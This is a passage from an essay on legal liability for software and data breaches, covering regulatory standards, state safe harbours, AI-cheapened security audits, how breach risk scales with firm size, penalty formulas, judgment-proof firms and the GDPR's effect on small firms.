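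The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has developed a standard more informally, through settlements with careless companies. Musser cites a review of 47 FTC enforcement actions, which suggests that the agency has required a consistent but adaptable set of minimum practices, although its authority over cybersecurity remains in doubt. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, considers lawsuits the wrong tool and would rather make vendors disclose how they develop software, building on President Biden's rules for federal suppliers, which have been partly rolled back.

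A new administration can withdraw a regulator's standard much faster than Congress can repeal a law. In January 2025, after a Chinese espionage campaign called Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American telecoms companies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. Carriers would also have had to certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risk. The ruling rested on a statute about police wiretaps, and in November, under new leadership, the commission rescinded it as unlawful and ineffective (FCC, 2025). Biden administration officials had argued that basic measures such as prompt patching and stronger logins for administrators would have made the campaign much harder, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

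Regulators also rely on outsiders for ideas. Just Security predicts that security companies will lobby for rules that require their own products, and that large vendors will welcome burdensome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Better independent research would help, but companies currently hold most of the data.

### Would limiting who can sue make the standard easier?

Musser thinks the debate has focused too much on defining reasonable care and too little on whom a developer owes a duty to and what that duty covers.

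The usual distinction between vulnerabilities, which are exploitable flaws, and other bugs leaves out crashes like CrowdStrike's, and he thinks it is also too blurry for a court to apply. Some bugs become exploitable only on a computer with certain settings, or only after someone invents a new technique. Suppose the vendor knew about the timing error, believed that it only produced an occasional error message, and put off the repair. If an attacker later found a way to use the error to expose records, the court would have to decide whether the vendor had ignored a vulnerability or an ordinary bug that later became one.

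Musser would judge developers as courts judge lawyers accused of malpractice, and he would limit who can sue. He expects these changes together to make a precise definition of reasonable care less urgent. The limit would reduce the damage from a wrong verdict, but the clinic and the vendor would still each call experts to argue about whether a competent developer would have caught the timing flaw.

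### Safe harbours in state law

Several states have adopted safe harbours for data holders, beginning with Ohio in 2018. In Ohio, a business sued over a data breach has a complete defence to claims that its security was unreasonable if it proves that it created, maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. How extensive the programme must be depends on factors such as the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. The law is an incentive and sets no minimum standard, so a business without a programme simply lacks the defence.

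The clinic would probably not qualify for the defence in the login case, because it did not follow its written programme. If the programme had allowed 90 days for installing patches, the clinic would have followed it, and the court would have to decide whether 90 days "reasonably conforms" to a framework that may give no number. Utah's 2021 law deals with part of this problem by denying the defence to a company that had actual notice of a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Connecticut's law of the same year protects companies only from punitive damages. In the timing case, the clinic should win in Ohio and Utah because it had done everything it could.

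Ohio relied mainly on standards from NIST, the federal standards agency, as Choi notes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*. Choi is sceptical of the growing hope that NIST's documents also offer a quick fix for software liability. NIST's best-known security framework lists outcomes for an organisation to work towards but sets no pass mark, so it is more useful to a manager planning a budget than to a jury deciding whether security was negligent.

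New Jersey legislators considered going further with a bill, described in R Street's *Software liability*, that would have offered a safe harbour on similar terms but given people no right to sue over a breach. Even someone whose records leaked from a company with no security programme would have had no claim under it.

### The 2026 telecommunications bill

In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in response to Salt Typhoon. The bill would create a working group of officials, carriers, suppliers and outside experts to write voluntary best practices. Independent assessors could certify companies that follow them. The group would have 18 months to write the practices and would review them every two years or after a major incident, according to *Bipartisan Senate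 leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

Cruz defended the voluntary approach as better than "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". Warner, who had criticised the FCC for abandoning mandatory rules, called the bill "a good start".

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, calls the proposal dangerous. In EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, he objects that it would limit companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. In public, the sponsors focus mainly on the voluntary practices.

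Certification could affect lawsuits even without immunity, because a carrier could show a jury its certificate as evidence of reasonable care. If the certificate also blocked lawsuits, the group's best practices would in effect become the legal standard, and the group's industry members would choose one of its two chairs. But carriers have little reason to pay an assessor for a certificate that gives them nothing. Utah's exception for threats that a company knew about would be a reasonable compromise.

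The bill may not get that far, because it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced it in November while Democrats, who take over the majority in January, boycotted the meeting (Johnson, 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*).

### How AI changes what is reasonable

EPIC considers the bill especially badly timed because AI systems have become so good at finding flaws. Butler's latest example is PHP, a free programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after audits using models from OpenAI and Google (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, October 2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily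 limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026).

Before those audits, a company that had missed the PHP flaws could say, as with the timing flaw, that everyone else had missed them too. This defence weakens as audits become cheaper. Suppose the clinic's patient website runs on PHP, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that criminals will find such a flaw first and use it to steal the clinic's records. The expected harm is $2,000. Suppose also that a thorough audit of PHP costs $5 million with human experts and $20,000 with AI models.

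Once a security fix is out, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. As an example with invented figures, suppose this takes them weeks. A clinic that waits two weeks for its regular maintenance to install the fix might then add 0.05 percent to its chance of a leak. If AI lets attackers find the flaw in a day, waiting might add 1 percent.

| Precaution | Without AI models | With AI models |
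|---|---|---|
| Clinic audits PHP | Costs $5M, prevents $2,000 of harm | Costs $20,000, prevents $2,000 |
| Vendor of a PHP program used by 2,000 such clinics audits PHP | Costs $5M, prevents $4M | Costs $20,000, prevents $4M |
| Clinic installs the fix that night, not two weeks later | Costs $1,500, prevents $1,000 | Costs $1,500, prevents $20,000 |

Under the Hand test, the clinic never has to audit PHP, whether people or AI would do the work. The vendor's failure to audit it was reasonable at the price of human labor but is negligent at the price of AI. Waiting for regular maintenance also becomes negligent at the AI price.

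The vendor's result also undermines Just Security's 2023 argument that it is preposterous to expect developers to check packages like pandas as closely as their own code. Pandas is a free data-analysis package of more than a million lines, and the example was a 1,000-line program built on it. The argument was fair when people had to do the checking, and it still is for a hobbyist, but it is much weaker for a company with 2,000 paying customers.

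Courts have required more than an industry's usual practice before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios for that purpose at the time, but radios were cheap and useful, and Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable.

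However, a court should let a vendor rely on someone else's audit if it was competent and recent. If 500 vendors each audited PHP, they would spend $10 million looking for the same flaws, and after the first few audits, each additional one would prevent far less than $4 million of harm.

The case for patching overnight depends on the 1 percent, and the evidence from October is mixed. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Most sites that waited five days seem to have avoided a break-in. A court should judge a company's decision by what it could have known on 21 October, when some large organisations were worried enough to restrict their own sites. The clinic would have to close its website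 for a day, at a cost of $3,000, only if that cut the chance of a leak by more than 0.15 percent.

Hurried patches can also break things. If the overnight fix has a 5 percent chance of taking down the clinic's site, at a cost of $10,000, the expected cost of the precaution rises from $1,500 to $2,000, which is still clearly worthwhile. It might not be worthwhile for a hospital that would have to postpone operations if the patch failed.

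AI could give juries better evidence than the opinions of paid experts. An expert could take a model that the vendor could have used at the time, run it repeatedly on the program as it was then, and report how often it finds the timing flaw. The vendor was probably careless if the model finds the flaw in nine runs out of ten, but probably not if it finds it in only one out of a hundred. The expert would have to use the old model, because a newer one may be stronger or may have been trained on news reports about the flaw. AI companies regularly retire old models, so somebody would need to preserve them.

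It will be hard to update written standards fast enough. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a framework changes, and the telecoms working group would take up to 18 months to publish anything, while the attacks on the decoy servers came within five days of PHP's fixes. Rules based on known flaws also become more likely to discourage vendors from looking for flaws. A vendor that runs a model over its code may get 400 reports in an afternoon, and if the law treats each one as a known flaw, its lawyers may advise against running the model. A rule based on what a reasonable search would have found removes that incentive, because a vendor that refused to look would be liable for the same flaws.

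## How does expected liability change with the size of the firm?

The standard of care a court applies affects a firm's spending only through expected liability, which is the chance of a breach, times the chance that a court or regulator holds the firm liable, times the amount it then pays. That amount depends on how many records leak and on the rule for calculating the payment from them. All of these factors change with the size of the firm, at different rates, so a rule that barely affects one firm can bankrupt another. There is little evidence on how the chance of being held liable changes with size, but it probably rises, because lawyers prefer the biggest breaches.

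### How often breaches happen

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, compared 4,950 companies listed on American stock exchanges with the 400 of them that had breaches, 735 in all, between 2006 and 2015. They measured a company's size by its market value on the day before the breach, because news of a breach can push the share price down. The breached companies tended to be about ten times as large as listed companies in general, so breaches did not strike at random.

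The proportion of victims at each company size, divided by the proportion of all companies at that size, rose with market value to the power 0.6 for companies worth between $100 million and $100 billion. A company ten times as large therefore has about four times as many breaches (10^0.6 ≈ 4). Nine of the ten largest companies had at least one breach, and the bank HSBC had 17. But ten companies of equal size would still have two and a half times as many breaches in total as one company of their combined size. Some of the pattern may also come from reporting, since a leak at a famous bank is more likely to make the news than one at a small manufacturer.

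The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) includes firms too small to be listed on the stock market. It uses a database of more than 150,000 publicly reported incidents, including ransomware and system failures as well as data leaks. The table gives two of the study's measures for firms in each band of annual revenue.

| Revenue | Incidents relative to number of firms | Yearly chance of at least one incident, compared with the median organisation |
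|---|---|---|
| Less than $10M | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10M to $100M | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100M to $1B | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1B to $10B | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10B to $100B | 77 | 2.49 |
| More than $100B | 620 | 3.46 |

The first measure is useful only for comparing the bands, because half an incident a year for every firm with revenue below $10 million would come to millions of incidents, and the study counts about 12,000 a year in total. Revenue rises tenfold from each band to the next, and the incident rate rises about fourfold on average. Wheatley and colleagues found a similar relationship with different data and a different measure of size, which makes the power of 0.6 more believable.

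The second measure rises much more slowly, with the largest firms only six times as likely as the smallest to have an incident. The Cyentia Institute calculated it from organisations already in its database, which leaves out the many small firms that have never reported an incident. The measure also counts a firm with ten incidents in a year the same as a firm with one. A firm may have to pay for every leak, so the first measure is the better guide to expected liability.

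The yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for small firms since 2008 and fallen for firms with revenue above $100 billion. The study's list of key findings and a later chapter agree on these trends but differ on the details. The key findings put the drop for the largest firms at 50 percent, while the chapter puts it at a third. The study also defines small firms as those with revenue below $1 billion in one of these places and below $100 million in the other. The data do not show the cause, but the study suggests that large firms' security budgets may have grown enough to offset the extra risk, or that criminals may have turned to easier targets.

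Firms' defences do not improve steadily with size either. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, a blog post from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, uses scores from CyberCube, a company that rates firms' security. Exposure to attack rises with revenue in every sector. Security scores are fairly high for very small firms, dip for firms with revenue between $1 million and $10 million, and rise sharply for the largest. The post calls the firms in the dip "mid-size", although most people would call them small, and explains that they are rich enough to attract criminals but often cannot afford strong defences.

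These scores come from models and partly reflect how likely a firm is to suffer an attack, so a tiny firm may score well only because attackers have ignored it. If the dip is real, though, the firms that most need a reason to improve also have little money to lose.

A firm's size is only a rough guide to its risk. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) found that adding firm-specific information to industry and revenue substantially improved predictions of whether and how often a firm would have incidents.

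### How many records leak

Wheatley and colleagues also studied 298 breaches of more than 1,000 records at listed American companies. They focused on the 90th percentile of breach size, which only one breach in ten exceeds. According to their text, it rises with market value to the power 0.66 for companies worth up to $10 billion, then levels off. Within that range, a company ten times as large would lose about 4.6 times as many records in a breach at the 90th percentile.

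They think this is because attackers usually break into one part of a company at a time. Sony, for example, had a breach at its PlayStation Network in 2011 and a separate attack on its film studio in 2014. Earlier research found that the size of a company's largest division grows roughly as the company's size to the power two-thirds, which nearly matches both of their results. Attacks on one part at a time would also explain why large companies have many small leaks.

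However, the paper is inconsistent about the 0.66 figure. Its chart caption gives 0.66 as the slope for the 30th percentile and only 0.18 for the 90th, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the caption is right, the worst breaches hardly grow with company size.

An earlier estimate, in Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), was much higher. Using data from 269 universities and 105 listed companies, they found that the 99th percentile of losses grows as the number of employees to the power 1.3, so an organisation ten times as large could lose about twenty times as many records. They suggested that large organisations may store more records per employee, attract more attackers and have more outside connections to defend. The two estimates are of different quantities. A university can hold records on several generations of students without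 employing many more people, and the 99th percentile of losses need not grow at the same rate as the 90th.

Multiplying breach frequency by breach size shows that a larger company should expect to lose more records a year, but it does not show that the number rises faster than market value. Frequency grows as s^0.6 and size as s^0.66, where s is market value, so their product is s^1.26, and a company ten times as large would lose about 18 times as many records. This is a fair rough estimate for companies worth between $100 million and $10 billion, if the 0.66 is correct. With the caption's 0.18 instead, the figure is about six times. Above $10 billion, where breach size levels off, it is about four times.

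It also doesn't give the average number of records lost, which depends mostly on a few enormous breaches beyond the 90th percentile. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that by 2015, a breach of more than 50,000 records had a 10 percent chance of exceeding 10 million. They put the largest possible breach at that time at about 200 million records, but warned that a rare outlier could exceed any such limit. Yahoo had already suffered such an outlier in 2013, when a breach affected nearly 3 billion accounts, although its full scale became known only later.

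Financial losses behave similarly. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimate that in most cases the average loss is infinite, so the average of recorded incidents does not settle on a stable value as more are added. Any single figure for the expected cost of a breach is therefore much less reliable than it looks.

### What an incident costs firms today

The cost of a data breach grows more slowly than the number of records exposed. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) reports two estimates by other researchers. One estimate covers breaches of moderate size and finds that cost rises with the number of records to the power 0.76, so ten times the records cost about six times as much. The other includes much larger breaches and finds a power of 0.3, so ten times the records cost twice as much. The average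 cost was $148 a record in breaches of up to 100,000 records, but between $1 and $5 a record in most breaches of more than 50 million. One reason is that thieves need a long time to exploit a huge collection of records, which gives everyone else time to limit the damage.

The Cyentia Institute groups firms by revenue and reports each group's median loss per incident and its 95th percentile, the loss that one incident in twenty exceeds.

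| Revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100M | $357,000 | $9.1M |
| $100M to $1B | $466,700 | $12.3M |
| $1B to $10B | $1.8M | $61.8M |
| More than $10B | $2.2M | $266.2M |

At the median loss for its revenue band, a group of clinics with revenue of $20 million would lose 1.8 percent of a year's revenue, and a retailer with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.004 percent, a share about 400 times smaller. At the 95th percentile, the clinics would lose 46 percent and the retailer 0.5 percent. The clinics are in the lowest band, which is wide, so they may lose less than these figures imply, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

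Insurance claims also show larger firms losing more per incident but a smaller share of revenue. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which covers claims from 2020 to 2024, firms with revenue below $2 billion lost an average of $325,000 per incident, or 0.3 percent of their average revenue of $108 million. Larger firms lost an average of $11.9 million, or 0.1 percent of their average revenue of $12.5 billion. Among the smaller firms, 0.7 percent of claims reached $5 million, compared with 24 percent among the larger firms.

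A large firm also has more incidents each year, and the two sources disagree on whether its yearly losses are then a larger share of revenue. The Cyentia table implies that a firm with $12.5 billion in revenue has about 11 times as many incidents as one with $108 million. On the insurers' figures, its yearly losses would then be more than three times as large a share of revenue. But the $50 billion retailer, with about 37 times as many incidents as the clinics, would still lose a smaller share of revenue, both at the median and at the 95th percentile. The insurers' average for large firms comes from only 115 claims and was $4.9 million in 2024 alone, so I would not give it much weight.

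Neither source contains much about liability itself. In the database that the Cyentia Institute also uses, Eling and colleagues found a known financial loss for only 5 to 10 percent of the incidents in each category. These losses are mostly direct, such as repairs, lost sales and lawsuits, and exclude any harm to the people whose data was leaked.

### How the payment rule changes the result

A legislator can set liability at a sum per record, or cap it at a flat amount, a percentage of turnover, or the higher of those two. The table applies each rule to one leak at each of three hypothetical firms. The number of records leaked grows with turnover (used in place of market value) to the power of 0.66, and levels off for the largest firm. The flat and percentage caps come from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and serve only as an example of the formula.

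| Rule | Turnover €10M, 100,000 records | Turnover €1B, 2M records | Turnover €100B, 10M records |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 a record | €5M (50% of turnover) | €100M (10%) | €500M (0.5%) |
| At most €15M | €15M (150%) | €15M (1.5%) | €15M (0.015%) |
| At most 2.5% of turnover | €250,000 (2.5%) | €25M (2.5%) | €2.5B (2.5%) |
| At most €15M or 2.5%, whichever is higher | €15M (150%) | €25M (2.5%) | €2.5B (2.5%) |

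Charging a fixed sum per record makes liability proportional to harm, at least if each exposed record causes the same amount of harm. It also removes the current discount for large breaches, since the ten-millionth record costs as much as the first. But it takes half a year's sales from the smallest firm and only a tiny share of sales from the largest.

A flat maximum of €15 million hardly matters to the largest firm, which takes in that much in sales in about an hour and twenty minutes. A maximum set as a percentage of turnover is equally painful for firms of every size, but it doesn't depend on how much data they hold. Equifax, with records on 147 million people and sales of about $3.4 billion, would have faced a maximum of about $85 million, or 58 cents a person. A steelmaker with the same sales and a few thousand staff records would have faced the same maximum.

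Under the combined rule, the maximum fine is a percentage of turnover for firms with a turnover above €600 million and the same fixed amount for all smaller firms. Both tiers of GDPR fines switch to a percentage at €500 million.

Larger firms have more breaches, which widens the differences between the penalty rules. Suppose a firm ten times as large has four times as many breaches and pays the full amount each time. Its expected yearly payment is four times as high under a flat maximum and 40 times as high under a percentage of turnover. Under a sum per record, it is about 18 times as high up to roughly €10 billion in turnover, and four times as high beyond that. Among the largest firms, a percentage rule therefore makes expected liability grow much faster than the harm. This matters less in practice than in the formulas, because regulators set fines far below the maximum, and almost all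 the large fines described earlier were less than 1 percent of sales.

### Firms that cannot pay

All of these sums assume that the firm can pay them. A party is judgment-proof if it owes more than its assets and insurance can cover. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has no reason to fear a $100,000 judgment more than a $30,000 one.

In the model, y is the firm's assets and L is the harm, which is larger than y. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L, as before. But under strict liability a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about its average costs, minimises x + p(x)y, because y is the most it can lose. It stops spending when the last dollar of care reduces its expected payments by one dollar, even though that dollar prevents L/y dollars of expected harm. If a firm with $10 million could do $50 million of harm, its last dollar of care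 prevents five dollars of expected harm, so it stops much too early.

Shavell's first proposition has two parts:

- Under strict liability, a firm with sufficiently low assets takes no care at all. Above some level of assets it takes some care, and more as its assets rise.
- Under negligence, a firm with low assets behaves as it would under strict liability. Above a certain level it jumps to the efficient level of care, and this happens while its assets are still smaller than the harm it could do.

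The jump happens because a careful firm owes nothing under negligence. Take a firm whose assets exactly equal the harm. If it is careless, it pays at least x* + p(x*)L in care and expected liability, where x* is the efficient level of care. If it takes efficient care, it pays only x*. Efficient care is cheaper by at least p(x*)L, so it is still cheaper for a firm with somewhat fewer assets.

The earlier example of the data holder shows how large the effect can be. A leak does $50 million of harm, and a $600,000 programme cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 4 to 2 percent. The table gives the firm's expected yearly cost, including the price of the programme if the firm buys it.

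| Assets | Strict liability, no programme | Strict liability, programme | Negligence, no programme | Negligence, programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | $0.4M | $0.8M | $0.4M | $0.6M |
| $20M | $0.8M | $1.0M | $0.8M | $0.6M |
| $40M | $1.6M | $1.4M | $1.6M | $0.6M |
| $50M or more | $2.0M | $1.6M | $2.0M | $0.6M |

Under strict liability the programme saves the firm 2 percent of its assets, which exceeds the programme's $600,000 cost only if the assets exceed $30 million. Under negligence it saves 4 percent, so assets above $15 million are enough. A firm with $20 million therefore buys the programme under negligence but not under strict liability, although the programme is equally worthwhile to society under both rules.

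Shavell assumes for simplicity that care does not use up the firm's assets. If the firm instead pays for the programme out of money that victims could otherwise claim, the threshold falls slightly under strict liability, to $29.4 million, and does not change under negligence. What counts as an asset matters more. Owners who would lose a profitable business in bankruptcy have more at stake than its buildings and bank balance, so the firm may behave as if it were richer.

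Higher damages give no extra incentive to a firm with assets below the threshold, because it already stands to lose everything it has. Suppose that only half of leaks lead to any payment. Under negligence the threshold doubles to $30 million, and higher damages cannot lower it. Under strict liability no firm buys the programme, however rich it is, because the programme saves at most 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000 a year, which is less than it costs. Doubling the damages to $100 million, the usual remedy when some firms escape payment, restores the incentive only for firms with assets above $60 million.

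The same limit applies to fines. In the example, the programme pays for itself under a negligence rule only if a careless firm expects to pay more than $15 million. A fine of 2.5 percent of turnover exceeds that sum only for firms with annual sales above $600 million. Ignoring the exchange rate, this is also the point where the EU's formula switches from a flat €15 million to the percentage. For smaller firms, the flat amount makes the threat serious, but only if they could pay most of it.

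Limited assets also change which breaches a firm worries about. A firm with $10 million in assets has no reason to distinguish a leak that does $20 million of harm from one that does $2 billion. The rare, enormous breaches that dominate the averages therefore influence almost only the largest firms' decisions.

### Which firms are likely to be judgment-proof

Small firms are more likely to be unable to pay for a leak, because their leaks shrink more slowly than their assets do. Suppose the data holder with 1 million records has assets of $50 million, just enough to pay for a leak, and a firm a tenth of its size has $5 million. If leak size grows with firm size to the power of 0.66, the smaller firm would lose about 220,000 records and do $11 million of harm, more than twice what it owns. A firm ten times as large as the data holder would do about $230 million of harm and have $500 million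 to pay for it. If the true power is 0.18, the small firm's harm would rise to about $33 million.

The Cyentia Institute found that the most expensive 5 percent of incidents cost the affected firm more than its annual revenue. In an earlier Cyentia study of the 103 largest incidents since 2015, costs ranged from 0.1 percent of revenue to almost 100 times revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These are mostly direct losses, which a firm has to bear before it pays its victims anything, so there may be little left for them to claim.

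Software vendors can face far greater liability than data holders of the same size. The studies of breach size count the records that an organisation itself lost, but a vendor's potential liability depends on how many records its customers hold. The vendor that faced $4 billion in claims in the earlier example might have a few dozen employees and almost no assets.

A judgment-proof firm may also do business that it should not do at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs a service that earns $1 million a year before the costs of security and leaks. Those costs are at least $1.6 million a year, counting everyone's losses, so the service should close. But under strict liability the firm expects to pay only $400,000 a year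 without the security programme, so it keeps the service open.

Shavell considers remedies besides compulsory insurance. Courts can extend liability to others with more money, such as a parent company, which helps if they can control what the firm does. Regulators can require precautions directly, which works even on a firm with no assets if it must comply before operating. But safety rules do not make the firm pay for the harm that remains, so it may still take on too much risky business.

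The law could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this would exclude the wrong firms. A chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of harm, but have such a low chance of an accident that its expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay $100,000 and might be fairly careful. A small company with good security and a large database would be in a similar position.

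## Does liability keep small firms out of the market?

Shavell's objection that asset requirements can shut out careful firms is part of a wider dispute about how liability affects small firms. Opponents of liability expect it to keep them out of the market. Every firm needs someone who understands security, a lawyer who knows the rules and perhaps an outside audit, and these cost a firm with 100,000 customers nearly as much as one with 1 million. One judgment can put a young firm out of business, so investors hesitate, and large customers may demand guarantees that only an established supplier can give. Some economists instead expect liability to favor small firms. Because a small firm can lose no more than it owns, it can charge less and attract the risky work that larger firms want to avoid.

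Both predictions can be true of the same firm. Suppose the data holder with 1 million customers, which can afford to pay for a leak, competes with a newcomer that has 100,000 customers and $1 million in assets. Liability is strict. As before, a leak does $50 of harm per customer, and the security programme halves a 4 percent yearly chance of a leak. The programme costs the large firm $600,000 a year. It would cost the newcomer $300,000, because a security team cannot be shrunk in proportion to the number of customers. The table shows each firm's expected yearly cost of security and leaks per customer.

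| Rule | Large firm | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Strict liability, and every firm must be able to pay in full | $1.60 | $2.00 |
| Strict liability, and every firm must buy the programme | $1.60 | $3.20 |

Under strict liability alone, the newcomer skips the programme and expects to pay 4 percent of its $1 million, or $40,000 a year. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, or $2.00 per customer. The newcomer can undercut the large firm by $1.20 per customer, even though its service costs society 40 cents more. If the law makes every firm buy the programme, the newcomer pays $3.00 per customer for precautions that prevent only $1.00 of harm. It would probably have to close, even if its customers would pay an extra 50 cents for its service.

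The middle rule gives the right answer. The newcomer stays in business if its customers value its service at least 40 cents more than the large firm's, and closes otherwise. A barrier to entry is a defect when it costs a firm more than the harm it prevents, but the law is right to exclude a firm that can stay in business only by leaving its victims unpaid. The result depends on how safe small firms are. If the newcomer's chance of a leak were 3 percent, its service would cost $1.50 per customer and would be the better of the two.

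### Does risky work move to small firms?

The best-known evidence comes from American industries whose workers handled dangerous substances. Companies' potential liability for occupational disease rose sharply in the early 1970s, and a large manufacturer could limit its liability by handing the most dangerous step of production to a small separate company and buying the result. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, used regressions to test whether companies had done this between 1967 and 1980. They measured how hazardous each industry was by how often its workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens, and found much more entry by small firms in the more hazardous industries. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations to large companies'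 outsourcing of risky work.

The increase may have other causes. Congress created a federal workplace-safety regulator in 1970, so hazardous industries faced new rules as well as new liability. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) offer another explanation in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*. In their model, small firms with few assets expect to pay less for accidents, so they can charge lower prices, and large firms hand off no work. If neither production nor safety becomes cheaper with scale, only the smallest firms survive once the law imposes liability. They see this as an addition to Ringleb and Wiggins' account, because a later study of the same data found more direct evidence that companies had split off stages of production.

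Van ’t Veld and colleagues also show that liability must favour large firms if a larger firm has no more accidents in total than a smaller one that spends the same on safety per unit of output. The large firm then spreads the cost of each accident over more sales, which outweighs the small firm's advantage of being able to escape damages through bankruptcy. Few industries are likely to meet this condition. In American primary metals around 1970, the injury rate in workplaces with 50 to 99 employees was almost 20 times the rate in those with 2,500 or more, but it would have had to be about 25 times to meet the condition.

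Data breaches are much further from meeting the condition, which requires that larger firms have no more breaches than smaller ones. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that a listed company ten times as large has about four times as many. Liability for data breaches could therefore favour either large or small firms. Large firms are certain to have an advantage where the condition holds, but they can also have one where it doesn't, if security is sufficiently cheaper at scale.

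Evidence from other industries is mixed. Che and Spier cite a study that found the oil industry became more integrated overall as its liability grew. But the share of tankers in the American trade that belonged to one-ship companies rose from 29.6 percent in 1980 to 45.5 percent in 1991. In 1990 Congress effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills, and some shippers prepared to split up their fleets in response. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so carry the liability, for 10 cents a barrel. Most of the eleven years came before the law, so it can explain only part of the rise. Owners of New York taxi fleets have also split them into companies with two or three cabs each. A count of companies would include all of these as small firms, although no small business had entered the market.

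In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) studied chemical spills in American states between 1987 and 1995, as more states adopted strict liability for polluters. They found signs that firms were moving riskier processes to smaller companies, and thought the practice was widespread. A later version of the paper concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number has not necessarily grown.

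When a company moves hazardous work to a small firm, victims may be unable to collect for the harm that firm causes. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences contaminated its plant and illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The government fined it $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

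A bank could similarly hand its customer records to a small contractor. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) models a company that hires an agent who may be unable to pay a fine. The agent takes less care as its share of the penalty rises, because part of that share will never be collected. If a $50 million penalty fell equally on the bank and a contractor with $1 million, they would pay only $26 million together. Pommey concludes that the hiring company should bear the whole penalty unless the agent has most of the bargaining power, because the company's bearing it all can then lead to too much care.

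Data leaks also differ from the hazards that Ringleb and Wiggins studied. Cancer can appear decades after exposure, when a small company may no longer exist. Most leaks that come to light do so within months or a few years, so a company has less time to move its assets or disappear. Ringleb and Wiggins's result is good evidence that firms restructure to avoid liability, but it is weak evidence of how much data holders would do so.

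### Small firms after the GDPR

The closest evidence on market entry by businesses that hold personal data comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the law caused about a third of the available apps to exit, and that entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Its model implies that, in the long run, people use apps about a third less than they would have without the law.

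*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised the concentration of the market by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

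The GDPR also appears to have cost small firms more. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, found that profits fell by 8 percent at companies exposed to the law. The fall was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that young European technology firms made fewer deals with investors after the law took effect, relative to American ones.

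These results fit the argument about fixed costs, but the GDPR is an imperfect proxy for liability for poor security because it regulates more than security. It also restricts what data companies may collect, requires a legal basis such as consent for using it, and gives people the right to see and delete their records. An app that made money by selling users' locations might close because of those restrictions, even if its security was good. A negligence rule for leaks would let it continue as long as it protected the data.

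The costs also come at different times. Under the GDPR, a firm has to do its paperwork before it has any customers. A firm liable only for negligence can start cheaply and add security as its database grows, although it risks a lawsuit if it waits too long. A strict liability rule might deter more of the firms that hold sensitive records. These firms earn little from advertising and were less affected by the restrictions on tracking.

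Losing some of these apps and suppliers may also have improved security, because when a website drops a small advertising supplier, one fewer company holds its visitors' data. The GDPR studies show that data rules can drive out small firms, but they do not establish how large the effect of security liability would be, or what share of the lost firms should have stayed.

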